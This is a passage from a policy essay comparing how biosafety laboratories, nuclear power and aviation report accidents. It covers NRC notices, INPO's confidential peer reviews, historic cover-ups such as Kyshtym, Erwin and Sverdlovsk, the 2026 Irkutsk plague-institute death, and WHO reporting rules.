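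Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) raises the possibility of a global reporting norm and the question of whether it would need enforcement or verification. It probably would, because without a way to check, a country that reported honestly would look worse than one that reported nothing.

### Whether openness earns trust

Gillum and colleagues argue that if laboratories had reported accidents to a neutral third party before COVID-19, there would have been less speculation and more data for judging whether the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. They suggest building on a database run by the biosafety association ABSA International. The database now covers only infections described in published papers.

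The Wuhan example shows the difficulty of disclosure as well as its appeal. Records would have reduced speculation only if people believed they were complete, and that would have depended on whether an outsider could check them. A file of voluntary reports with nothing from Wuhan in it would have persuaded few sceptics. The proposal to send reports to a neutral recipient is also more modest than it sounds, because the recipient could keep much of what it receives confidential.

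They offer no evidence that reading about accidents makes people trust laboratories more, and it could easily make them trust laboratories less at first. There is better evidence that people react badly when they discover that an institution has withheld something, as Boston University found with its tularemia infections and NASA with its pilot survey. This is a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't show that publishing everything will make a laboratory popular.

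### Objections to publishing

One objection is that raw counts mislead. Without a denominator, "273 releases" sounds alarming and six meningitis infections in five years sounds trivial. This is a reason to publish denominators too, which would mean collecting workforce numbers and hours along with incident reports. Rates based on small numbers would still be unstable. Canada's government public health laboratories had 262 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, the highest rate of any sector. That would be consistent with 11 incidents across 42 licences, so a few extra reports could change the ranking.

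The objection that honest laboratories would look worst is harder to answer. Canadian companies reported an average of 11.5 incidents per 1,000 licences from 2016 to 2023, while public health laboratories reported 165. Companies may do safer work or fewer risky procedures, or they may report less. Their reported incidents in 2024 exposed four people on average, the most of any sector, which would also fit with companies reporting only the larger ones. If the agency published a ranking by name, a hospital could improve its position most quickly by no longer filing reports.

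Regulators could reduce the incentive to hide incidents by naming laboratories only for events that are hard to hide, such as infections and escapes, and publishing smaller incidents without names. They could also publish the results when inspectors compare a laboratory's reports with its clinic's records. A laboratory whose clinic had treated several needlesticks but which had reported none would then look worse than one that had reported them all. These comparisons would cost money and would work only where inspectors visit.

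The third objection is that opponents of the research will use every disclosure against it. Gillum and colleagues say that some institutions keep accidents private because they fear misinformation from people who want to end genetic engineering or ban animal experiments. A contributor to *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology to an article by Gillum, complains that terms such as "dual use research of concern" have become political signals and fears that oversight will change with each administration. The suspended tuberculosis projects and the threats to HHS staff give these fears some basis.

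Secrecy has not kept emails and incident reports out of the dispute. They come out anyway, often years late, through requests from people who already have a case to make, and the delay looks like evidence of a cover-up. If every institution routinely posted its incidents, a hostile reader could still pick out the most alarming one, but anyone could compare it with the others. Leaving out names would mostly solve the separate problem of threats to individuals.

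### Proposals for an independent agency

Several groups want Congress to take oversight away from the agencies that fund research. The most detailed plan, from Snyder and colleagues, would create a "bioresponsibility authority" that reports to the president, takes over the Federal Select Agent Program, and regulates potentially high-risk work regardless of who funds it. Laboratories working with the most dangerous microbes would have to register, and basic information about the laboratories would be public unless it was classified or sensitive for law enforcement. The authority would also publish as much as it safely could about its reviews of risky experiments and the reasons for its decisions.

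A semi-independent incident board would collect reports of accidents and near misses. Nobody could use these reports to impose penalties or win a lawsuit, except in cases of recklessness, intentional misconduct or fraud. On request, the board could send its own investigators to find the cause of an incident. This comes close to combining aviation's systems for reporting and investigating incidents, but the NTSB doesn't need a request to investigate. If laboratories could decline a visit, the board might miss the accidents that most need an outside investigator.

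The public register would conflict with the 2002 act, so Congress would probably have to amend the act. Congress would have to weigh the benefit to neighbours and local health departments against the help that even a bare list of addresses would give an attacker.

Gillum and Moritz, with the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, proposed a similar body in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*. They pointed to an illegal company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens without proper precautions until officials discovered it by chance. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants an agile, independent agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* includes no-fault reporting in its design. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set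 up, focuses on waste in the current system. Its *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* describes inspectors from different agencies looking at the same things and asking the same questions.

A 2024 Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal policy of July 2026 provides for an independent review panel but does not move the select agent program or the NIH's reporting system.

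Some life scientists told Snyder and colleagues that new oversight would probably slow research. Another contributor to *Issues in Science and Technology* points out that the government already set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to do much of what Gillum wants. But that board only gives advice and works under the NIH, so its history is a better argument for independence than against it. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, a 2025 article on the executive order that led to the new policy, raises the more practical worry that federal rules depend on local biosafety staff to interpret them. It calls for federal money for training and shared incident reporting systems.

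An independent agency would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't necessarily be open. It would hold the same sensitive records, deal with the same institutions every day and want their cooperation, so Congress would have to write a duty to publish into the agency's founding law.

### Laboratories that no regulator knows

Every proposal so far assumes that regulators know which laboratories to ask. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, doubts this will remain true. Its August 2026 paper *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that AI is making advanced biological work easier and drawing more people into it. Some will be "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers with no biosafety staff. Most of these actors will mean no harm, but they will handle dangerous material at the edges of the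 usual rules or outside them.

Sudarshan and Hersman propose a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology. It would build on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program but include many more participants. They also want developers to require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. Insurers, investors and funders would check for the same standards. For "self-driving" laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out, they want containment standards and rules for when to stop an experiment.

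The access requirement may matter more than the registry. A hobbyist with no licence, grant or employer has little reason to report an accident, but he might accept a reporting duty in exchange for a tool he wants. This would work only while the most capable models stay behind such controls, because he would lose that incentive if he could download a capable model's weights. The registry would also need its own rules on publication. If it extended the select agent program's rules to the newcomers, their accident notifications would be exempt from release too.

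## How nuclear power combines public notices with private reviews

Nuclear power plants are obvious targets for sabotage and have armed guards, yet anyone can read about a fault at a named American plant, usually by the next working day. The companies that run the plants also inspect one another in confidence and keep the results from the public. Heavily guarded sites can therefore disclose faults publicly while keeping frank reviews private. It took several accidents before this system developed, and governments have hidden some of the worst accidents.

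### Reports within hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, created its notification rule in February 1980, less than a year after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, plants at first had to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. The NRC later gave less urgent events more time. Under the version in force in July 2026, which appears in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the main deadlines are:

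- One hour for a declared emergency, which the plant must first report to state or local authorities.
- Four hours for an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, or for a safety or environmental event that leads the company to issue a news release or notify another government agency.
- Eight hours for serious damage to the plant's safety barriers, a fault that could have disabled a vital safety function, or the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to hospital.

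If a pump fails and a reactor shuts down automatically, its operators have four hours to call the NRC's operations centre. According to the NRC official Furstenau (2024) in *Proposed Rule*, the centre circulates the report within the agency and normally posts it on the public website by the next business day. The notice names the plant and briefly describes the event. Within 60 days the company usually has to send a longer report, which the NRC also publishes. This report covers the cause, the safety consequences, the repairs and any similar events at the same plant, but it need not name an operator who made a mistake. The NRC also posts its assessment of each plant's performance, so neighbours can see whether the shutdown was unusual.

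Naming the plant adds little security risk because its location is already public. The NRC withholds details that would help an attacker, such as the guards' plans. It took its whole website offline in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and restored it in stages, including the event notices. Some notices disclose a weakness, such as a failed communications system, but the plant has often repaired it by the time anyone reads the notice.

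### A public notice that few people read

In November 2022 Xcel Energy found that its Monticello plant in Minnesota was leaking water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The company told the state and the NRC, and the NRC promptly posted a notice on its website, which hardly any of the plant's neighbours had a reason to check. Most local people learned of the leak only in March 2023, when the state and the company announced that about 400,000 gallons had escaped. Officials said that the water had stayed on the site and posed no danger to the public. Residents complained about the four-month delay, although nobody had broken the disclosure rules.

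Xcel had to notify the NRC because it had told a state agency about the leak. In 2024, the NRC's staff proposed abolishing that requirement and five others, including those covering contaminated people sent to hospital and faults that could have disabled a safety function. According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had petitioned in 2018 to end all immediate notices of nonemergency events. The NRC had trimmed its list of required notices before, most recently in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000).

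Furstenau acknowledged that the events would no longer appear on the public website. The staff argued that the NRC would still learn what it needed from its inspectors and the 60-day reports. That argument addresses the regulator's needs better than the neighbours', because the 60-day rule has no direct equivalent for notices about contaminated people or about leaks that a company reports to the state. One employee formally objected, partly because dropping the notices would conflict with the NRC's own principle of openness. Another suggested keeping several of them and allowing more than eight hours, which would relieve the companies with almost no loss to the public.

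The expected savings are small, at about $3.7 million for the whole industry, or roughly $40,000 per reactor, over the life of the rule, based on the NRC's undiscounted figures. Under NRC guidance, immediate notices are meant both to prompt urgent action and to help the agency respond to "heightened public concern". Notices about news releases and calls to other agencies mainly serve the second purpose, so the fact that they rarely need urgent action is a poor reason to drop them.

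In September 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman to justify each requirement that the agency was changing or removing, and questioned the combined effect on safety and public confidence. NRC staff have also recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours at plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*. If both changes go through, inspectors would have much less time to find events that plants no longer report.

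### Two accidents in 1957, and the rules after Chernobyl

Governments were slower than the NRC to accept openness, especially where reactors served weapons programmes. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Soviet Urals. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years but did not admit the accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of the accident by about 1960 but also kept them secret. Other countries stored liquid waste from plutonium production in tanks too, and the warning could have helped their engineers.

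Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers discovered a fire in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine drifted over farmland, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. The public knew about the accident but not its full causes. The physicist William Penney completed an inquiry within weeks, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish his report. Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear secrets and feared that the report would damage American confidence in British competence. The government published its own shorter account, which put much of the blame on the staff's errors of judgement. Penney's report came out in January 1988.

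Neither government could have kept a modern power reactor accident of this size secret for so long. On April 28, 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 700 miles away. The Soviet government made a brief announcement that evening. By the end of September, countries had negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country that has signed it must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and any country that could be affected, about an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

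The country where an accident happens decides whether it is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought the Mayak nuclear plant was the most likely source. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility. The detections made the release public, but outsiders could not establish its cause, so other plants learned little.

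The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA helped introduce in 1990, helps the public judge an event's importance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7, Kyshtym 6, and Windscale and Three Mile Island 5. The scale also covers near misses, so an event that released nothing can reach level 3 if most of the plant's layers of protection failed.

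A scale like this could make the yearly American total of laboratory releases easier to interpret. But countries rate their own events, and first ratings can be far too low. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and raised the rating to 7 a month after the accident began. The scale also excludes sabotage and theft.

### Inspections by other companies

The private reviews grew out of a failure to pass on a warning, much like the one after the near miss that preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling water, but they noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to send plants new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there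 made the same mistake, and the reactor core partly melted.

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to collect and share such lessons. According to GAO, every American nuclear power company joined within months, and INPO issued its first report on a significant event, with recommendations, within a year. By 2010, plants were sending it 3,000 to 4,000 reports a year. The plants' early reports mostly described broken equipment, and INPO had to train people before they would write about human error.

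INPO also evaluates each plant roughly every two years. Its teams, which include staff from rival companies, spend about two weeks watching people work. They grade the plant and send their report to the company's chief executive, but the public doesn't see it. NRC inspectors can read the report, but the agency generally does not keep a copy, so the public can't get it through a FOIA request.

INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, but it has other kinds of influence. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would ruin them all. It describes annual meetings at which executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's, which embarrassed those near the bottom. The companies also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's grades when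 setting premiums. Under federal law, if a serious accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, so each company has a financial interest in how carefully the others work.

Peer pressure sometimes fails for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its managers changed little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner, and the company's chief executive and president left soon afterwards. INPO's criticism seems to have had the most effect once the NRC had acted and the public knew about the problem.

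### The Critical Mass ruling

Legal protection as well as habit keeps INPO's documents private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC under FOIA for INPO's analyses of significant events. INPO had given them to the agency voluntarily, on condition that it did not pass them on. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information, and the two sides argued for eight years over whether the analyses qualified.

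In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington decided by seven votes to four that the industry's reports could be kept confidential. It ruled that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the supplier would not normally release it to the public. Critical Mass, the group seeking the reports, objected that an agency and an industry could agree to call a report voluntary just to hide it, even if the agency had the power to demand it. The majority replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a similarly broad test for confidential commercial information in general.

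Critical Mass had identified a real risk. In 1993 Public Citizen compared leaked INPO evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, and argued that the public assessments left out many of the problems INPO had found. Some of the omissions may have been minor, since INPO aims for excellence and the NRC enforces a minimum. But a regulator that relies on private reviewers to deal with a problem may see less need to write about it publicly.

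A laboratory version of INPO might not get the same ruling. The exemption covers commercial information, and it would be harder to argue that a university's near misses are commercial than a drug company's. In 1996 Congress passed a law protecting voluntary aviation safety reports from disclosure, and the NIH's proposed center for near misses would probably need a similar law.

Public reporting and private review both failed at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had been worried about cracks in the lid but had let the plant run until February instead of inspecting it by the end of 2001. GAO reported that INPO had been leaving plants to assess their own safety culture, and afterwards recommended that such assessments become a permanent requirement. The duty to publish did little good because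 the company's own records were false. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28 million.

### The spill at Erwin

The worst recent American failure of openness involved the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the Navy's reactors. On March 6, 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, and some flowed towards an elevator pit. If enough had collected in a deep pool, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction, and the NRC later judged that the radiation would probably have badly injured or killed at least one worker.

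The company told the NRC, as the rules required. The regulations for fuel plants, as published by FindLaw, require a report of certain serious events within 24 hours and a written account within 60 days. But the public saw nothing, because in 2004 the NRC had begun marking nearly all its papers about the plant "Official Use Only" at the request of the Navy's reactor programme, and had removed older ones from its public library. In February 2007 the NRC imposed a legally binding safety order on the company without publishing it, so nobody nearby could ask for a hearing.

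The spill became public because of a different law, which since 1974 has required the NRC to tell Congress each year about "abnormal occurrences", including the date, place, cause and remedy of each. The commissioners included the spill in their spring 2007 report, more than a year after it happened. Leaders of a House committee then protested that the secrecy had kept the public and Congress uninformed. The NRC published the order, offered the public a chance to request a hearing, and reversed the 2004 policy. It reviewed the withheld documents one by one and released everything in them that was not sensitive.

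The annual report continues, and the 2025 edition covered nine incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report* (2026). The select agent law requires a similar annual report to Congress, but that report need only give the "number and nature" of thefts, losses and releases. If the nuclear law had the same wording, a report to Congress in 2007 could have listed one uranium spill without giving its location.

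The security concern at Erwin was reasonable, since a thief would want to know how a site stores and moves weapons-grade uranium. The mistake was applying the label to everything about the plant, including a spill whose main lesson concerned pipes, drawings and an elevator pit. The blanket exemption for select agent notifications works the same way.

Secrecy can also keep an organisation from learning about itself. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, draws on declassified files and interviews with veterans to describe accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take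 off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan found many such close calls that the military had never learned from. People who reported them risked blame, and commanders preferred to treat a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. Classification made it harder for anyone outside the unit to disagree. The Cold War military he studied was more secretive and hierarchical than any university, but select agent laboratories can't read one another's notifications either.

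### Three fields compared

| | Nuclear power | Civil aviation | Select agent laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to the government | Within one to eight hours | Immediately after an accident | Immediately |
| What the public sees first | A notice, usually the next working day | A preliminary account, usually within about a month | A yearly total, up to 20 months later |
| Name of the site or operator | Published | Published | Withheld |
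| Who explains the cause | The company, with NRC inspectors checking | An independent board | The institution |
| Whether the public can read the explanation | Yes, usually after about 60 days | Yes, often after a year or more | Not from the program |
| Confidential channel | INPO | NASA's reporting system | A hotline that few people use |
| What stays secret | Security plans, INPO's evaluations | Reporters' names, cockpit audio | Release notifications, the list of sites |

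Nuclear companies and select agent laboratories have similar deadlines for reporting to their regulators, but the regulators treat the reports differently afterwards. A faster duty to report would therefore not bring laboratories closer to nuclear power's openness. American law protects laboratories' notifications from disclosure, although these are the reports most worth publishing. It gives little protection to frank accounts of small mistakes, because laboratories have no equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

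### How far laboratories could follow

INPO could recruit the whole industry within months because a few dozen companies owned all the plants. The United States still has only about 95 power reactors, on fewer than 60 sites, and each site has a large staff who know the reporting rules. There are about four times as many registered select agent sites as reactor sites, and hospitals also come across select agents by chance. If every hospital exposure required a public notice the next day, most of the notices would report that someone had opened a patient's sample on a bench.

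The eight sites with approval for BSL-4 work are much more like nuclear plants. They are large, expensive and heavily guarded, their locations are mostly well known, and their scientists publish papers about the viruses they study. The NRC's approach would fit them with few changes. A short public notice, with security details removed, would follow any serious exposure or loss of containment, and a fuller account would come later. The case for this approach is weaker for a small BSL-3 laboratory that has never told anyone what it holds.

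Radiation is also much easier to detect than a microbe. Nuclear workers wear badges that record their dose, and radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at the Forsmark plant in Sweden. A company that hides a large release must therefore expect others to detect it. A needlestick sets off no alarms, so if publishing accident reports makes people more tempted to stay silent, the effect will be greater in laboratories than in power plants.

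The contrast isn't complete. Instruments detect only what reaches them. Tritium leaked from pipes at the Braidwood plant in Illinois several times from 1996 onwards, and the owner did not tell the public until 2005. Laboratories also have some records that a worker can't easily alter, such as logs of air pressure and clinic visits. Blood tests can detect some exposures, as a radiation badge does, and they revealed the apparent Q fever exposures at Texas A&M. They work only for some microbes, though, and only if the laboratory also tests people who feel well.

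Nuclear plants and laboratories differ most in the financial pressures they face. An idle reactor can cost its owner around a million dollars a day. Where a state regulates electricity prices, officials can refuse to let the company pass that cost on to its customers. This gives managers a strong reason to prevent accidents and, as at Davis-Besse, a reason to put off an inspection that might close the plant. Laboratories seldom lose grants because of accidents, and no insurer charges one university more because another university's laboratory has had one.

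Animal research has the closest equivalent to INPO. AAALAC International, a private accreditation body, sends peer reviewers to member institutions every three years. It keeps their findings confidential but publishes the names of accredited institutions, and many universities value accreditation enough to fix the problems reviewers find. A funder could similarly require a recent peer review before paying for BSL-3 or BSL-4 work, without asking to see the report. That would give the reviewers some of the leverage that INPO gets from insurers. On its own, though, this requirement would not let the public see what the reviewers found, and laboratories might still ignore them, as Peach Bottom's managers did until the NRC shut the plant down.

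## Official silence after a suspected leak

Unlike a large release of radiation, a laboratory leak does not set off alarms in other countries. The authorities who may be at fault usually hold the tissue samples, the accident log and the list of witnesses, so everyone else has to judge from what those authorities release and what other people let slip.

### A death in Irkutsk

Daria Shipilova, a 28-year-old laboratory assistant at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia, entered hospital with severe pneumonia on September 29, 2026 and died on the night of October 1–2. Russia has a network of these institutes because the plague bacterium lives in wild rodents across much of the country. Young (2026) found in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* that a D. N. Shipilova at the institute had co-written a study involving the plague bacterium earlier that year. Plague can infect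 the lungs, and this form, called pneumonic plague, spreads from person to person.

The tabloid site Life.ru reported on the morning of October 2 that she had died of pneumonic plague, crediting another outlet, SHOT. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) also attributed her death to plague that day, citing media reports and a regional leader. Alexei Tsydenov, who heads the neighbouring republic of Buryatia, said she had died of plague, then added "maybe", according to The Moscow Times' *Officials Seek to Reassure Public After Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute Worker’s Death* (2026).

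The accident story had weaker sources. Open Magazine's *WHO Says Russia Reports No Plague Cases in Irkutsk* (2026) traced it through Euronews to unnamed people close to the regional security services, who suggested that a test tube had broken. Gefen's *Mystery in Siberia* (2026) reported that the authorities had opened a criminal investigation into safety failures. But experts interviewed by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, thought a broken tube was unlikely.

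Officials at first acted as if they feared something serious. They isolated about 200 people who had been in contact with her, and the regional governor, Igor Kobzev, said her hospital was under quarantine because of "a particularly dangerous infection". Russia's chief public health officer, Anna Popova, flew to Irkutsk the same day. Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), a translation of a report by the local outlet People of Baikal, describes how a crew disinfecting the building where she had lived told residents that a young woman had died of "a deadly virus". When a crew returned in protective suits and a neighbour asked what they were spraying for, one of them said it was for cockroaches. By then, pro-government news sites had deleted their reports of plague.

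On October 4 Popova's agency, Rospotrebnadzor, announced that Shipilova had died of pneumonia of unknown cause and that tests had found no microbes connected with her work, and it denied that there had been any accident. On October 7 it said that nearly 5,000 laboratory tests had found no dangerous microbes and that two commissions had inspected the institute, according to Xinhua's *No epidemic risks from pneumonia case in Russia's Irkutsk* (2026). The Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, added that she had been vaccinated against the infections she worked with. The next day the governor announced that preventive measures were complete and that she had had "community-acquired pneumonia" (Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026)). That term covers any pneumonia caught outside a hospital, whatever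 the microbe, so it would not rule out infection in a laboratory.

Some of these statements conflict. On October 6 Russia told WHO that observation of all the contacts was over, but a day later Rospotrebnadzor said it was over for more than 90% of them. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that WHO had published a position that there was no epidemic risk, but WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had just asked Russia to identify the cause of the pneumonia and the pathogen that had prompted the public health measures, and to explain reports that a second employee was ill.

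In its October 10 outbreak notice, *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), WHO reported that all the contacts had stayed well and that it had found no evidence of continuing spread, but called the missing diagnosis a "key uncertainty". On October 27, Young (2026) reported in *Russia’s plague lab mystery* that officials had still not named a cause or explained the scale of their response. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2026) shows no second notice on Irkutsk up to November 17.

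The official account could be true. If the cause had been pneumonic plague, at least one of the 200 contacts might well have caught it, although antibiotics would have protected any who took them in time. Doctors also often fail to find the cause of pneumonia. In a large CDC study published in 2015, researchers detected a pathogen in only 38% of the American adults hospitalized with pneumonia. Doctors would search more thoroughly after a death at a plague institute, but they could still fail to find the cause.

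The quarantine also has a simple innocent explanation. A woman who worked with plague had died of a lung infection, and doctors would have been reckless not to isolate her contacts until the results came back. Officials could have explained this on the first day without harm to themselves. They apparently didn't, which is odd but poor evidence of a leak, because officials who are used to saying little may do so even when they have nothing to hide.

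The way Russia organises its oversight gives outsiders a better reason for doubt. In Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026), the political scientist Judy Twigg points out that Rospotrebnadzor owns the anti-plague institutes, enforces the country's health rules and is the official channel to WHO. According to The Moscow Times, the finding that there was no accident came from the institute's own commission and from Rospotrebnadzor. Everyone who has vouched for the institute therefore either works there or runs it. Twigg adds that Russia has spent four years accusing Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories, which would make a leak of its own especially embarrassing to admit.

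### What a state must tell WHO

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly 200 countries, determine what Russia had to report to WHO. *Did Russia play by the rules in reporting lab worker's death?* (Emanuel, 2026) summarises the duty as reporting any death that could signal a coming outbreak, but the treaty's test is more complicated. A country must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the event might become an international emergency. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For others, including pneumonic plague, and for events of unknown cause, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes.

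| Question | Irkutsk on October 2 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Arguably, with one death and about 200 contacts in isolation |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, a severe illness of unknown cause in a young plague researcher |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Possibly, if it was pneumonic plague |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably not yet |

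By this test Russia probably should have notified WHO. Its best defence is that by October 4, when the 48 hours were up, it had negative tests for plague and no other patients, so the first and third answers had become no. Reasonable officials could disagree about that, and the treaty leaves the initial judgement to the country concerned, much as the nuclear notification convention does.

Under the regulations, WHO can also use press reports and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to verify them. The government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours and send what information it has. WHO learned of Shipilova's death from the media on October 2 and wrote to Russia on October 3. According to Twigg, Russia answered on October 6. That was late unless Russia had acknowledged the request earlier.

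If a government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Its director-general can also declare an international emergency against the government's wishes, after consulting that government and a committee of experts. But WHO can't send in inspectors uninvited, demand a tissue sample or fine anyone. A dispute between two countries can go to arbitration only if both agree. Publicity is therefore the strongest tool WHO has in a case like Irkutsk, where one death and no known spread would hardly justify declaring an emergency.

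Twigg concludes that no international instrument obliges Russia to disclose a containment failure at the institute, if there was one. This is true of most laboratory accidents but slightly overstated for serious ones. A country must give WHO all relevant public health information about any event that might become an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source", and its reports should include the source of the risk where possible. This rule would cover a leak that started an outbreak, but probably not one that killed a single worker and spread no further, although a report of that leak would be just as useful to other laboratories.

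WHO also has less influence than it used to. The United States, historically its largest funder, completed its withdrawal in January 2026, and WHO cut its planned budget by a fifth. Scientists also used to have informal contacts. Paul Keim, an American plague specialist who describes the institute's director as a friend, might once have learned more from a telephone call than WHO did from a formal request, but he says that scientific ties with Russia fell apart after it invaded Ukraine.

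### Thirteen years of tainted meat

The Soviet government kept to a false account of a much larger accident for 13 years. In April and May 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Emigré newspapers and American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, an army laboratory in the south of the city, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow in 1980. An offensive weapons programme there would have breached the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors. A country can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

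The contaminated-meat explanation persuaded some well-informed people. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and people can catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with slides and case histories, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found their account plausible.

The KGB took away the hospital records in Sverdlovsk, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, quietly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed the worst damage in the lymph nodes of the chest, where anthrax does its harm when people inhale the spores. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, told a newspaper that the military had caused it.

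Meselson, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and other specialists arrived the following month. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reconstructed the leak without any records from the army:

1. They started with an official list of 68 people who had died, with their addresses, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the pathologists' notes.
2. They interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where each victim had been during working hours. On a map of these places, most of the victims fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military site to the southern edge of the city.
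3. Several victims who otherwise had no reason to be in the strip had attended army reserve training there in the week beginning Monday, April 2. Old weather records from the airport showed that the wind blew from the north that day, along the strip, and seldom did so on other days around that time.
4. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further south, up to about 50 kilometres away, on the same line.

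The team concluded that a plume of spores had escaped from the site on April 2 and killed at least 66 people. The pattern of infections suggested that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and about a gram. Tainted meat could not explain why the cases fell along a strip, or why none of the known victims was a child, since families eat together.

The map showed where the spores came from but not how they got out. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machines without replacing it. His account was secondhand, and he dated the mistake to Friday, March 30, when the wind was blowing in the wrong direction. Russia has never published the military's records, so outsiders can't check his account.

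The denial ended because the Soviet Union collapsed and a president who had seen the events from the inside chose to talk, not because of the scientists' work. Their work did make the admission hard to withdraw, which has mattered because some Russian officials have since gone back to a natural explanation. The scientists could do this because so much of the evidence was outside the army's control. Some was at weather stations, in cemeteries and with widows, kept by people who did not know its value. Pathologists had kept other evidence at some personal risk.

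Secrecy also held back medical knowledge. Some victims fell ill about six weeks after the spores had passed, much later than most doctors expected. Partly because of that finding, American officials in 2001 recommended 60 days of antibiotics for people exposed to the anthrax letters. If the letters had arrived before 1992, officials would have had much less reason to choose such a long course.

### What investigators could not get from Wuhan

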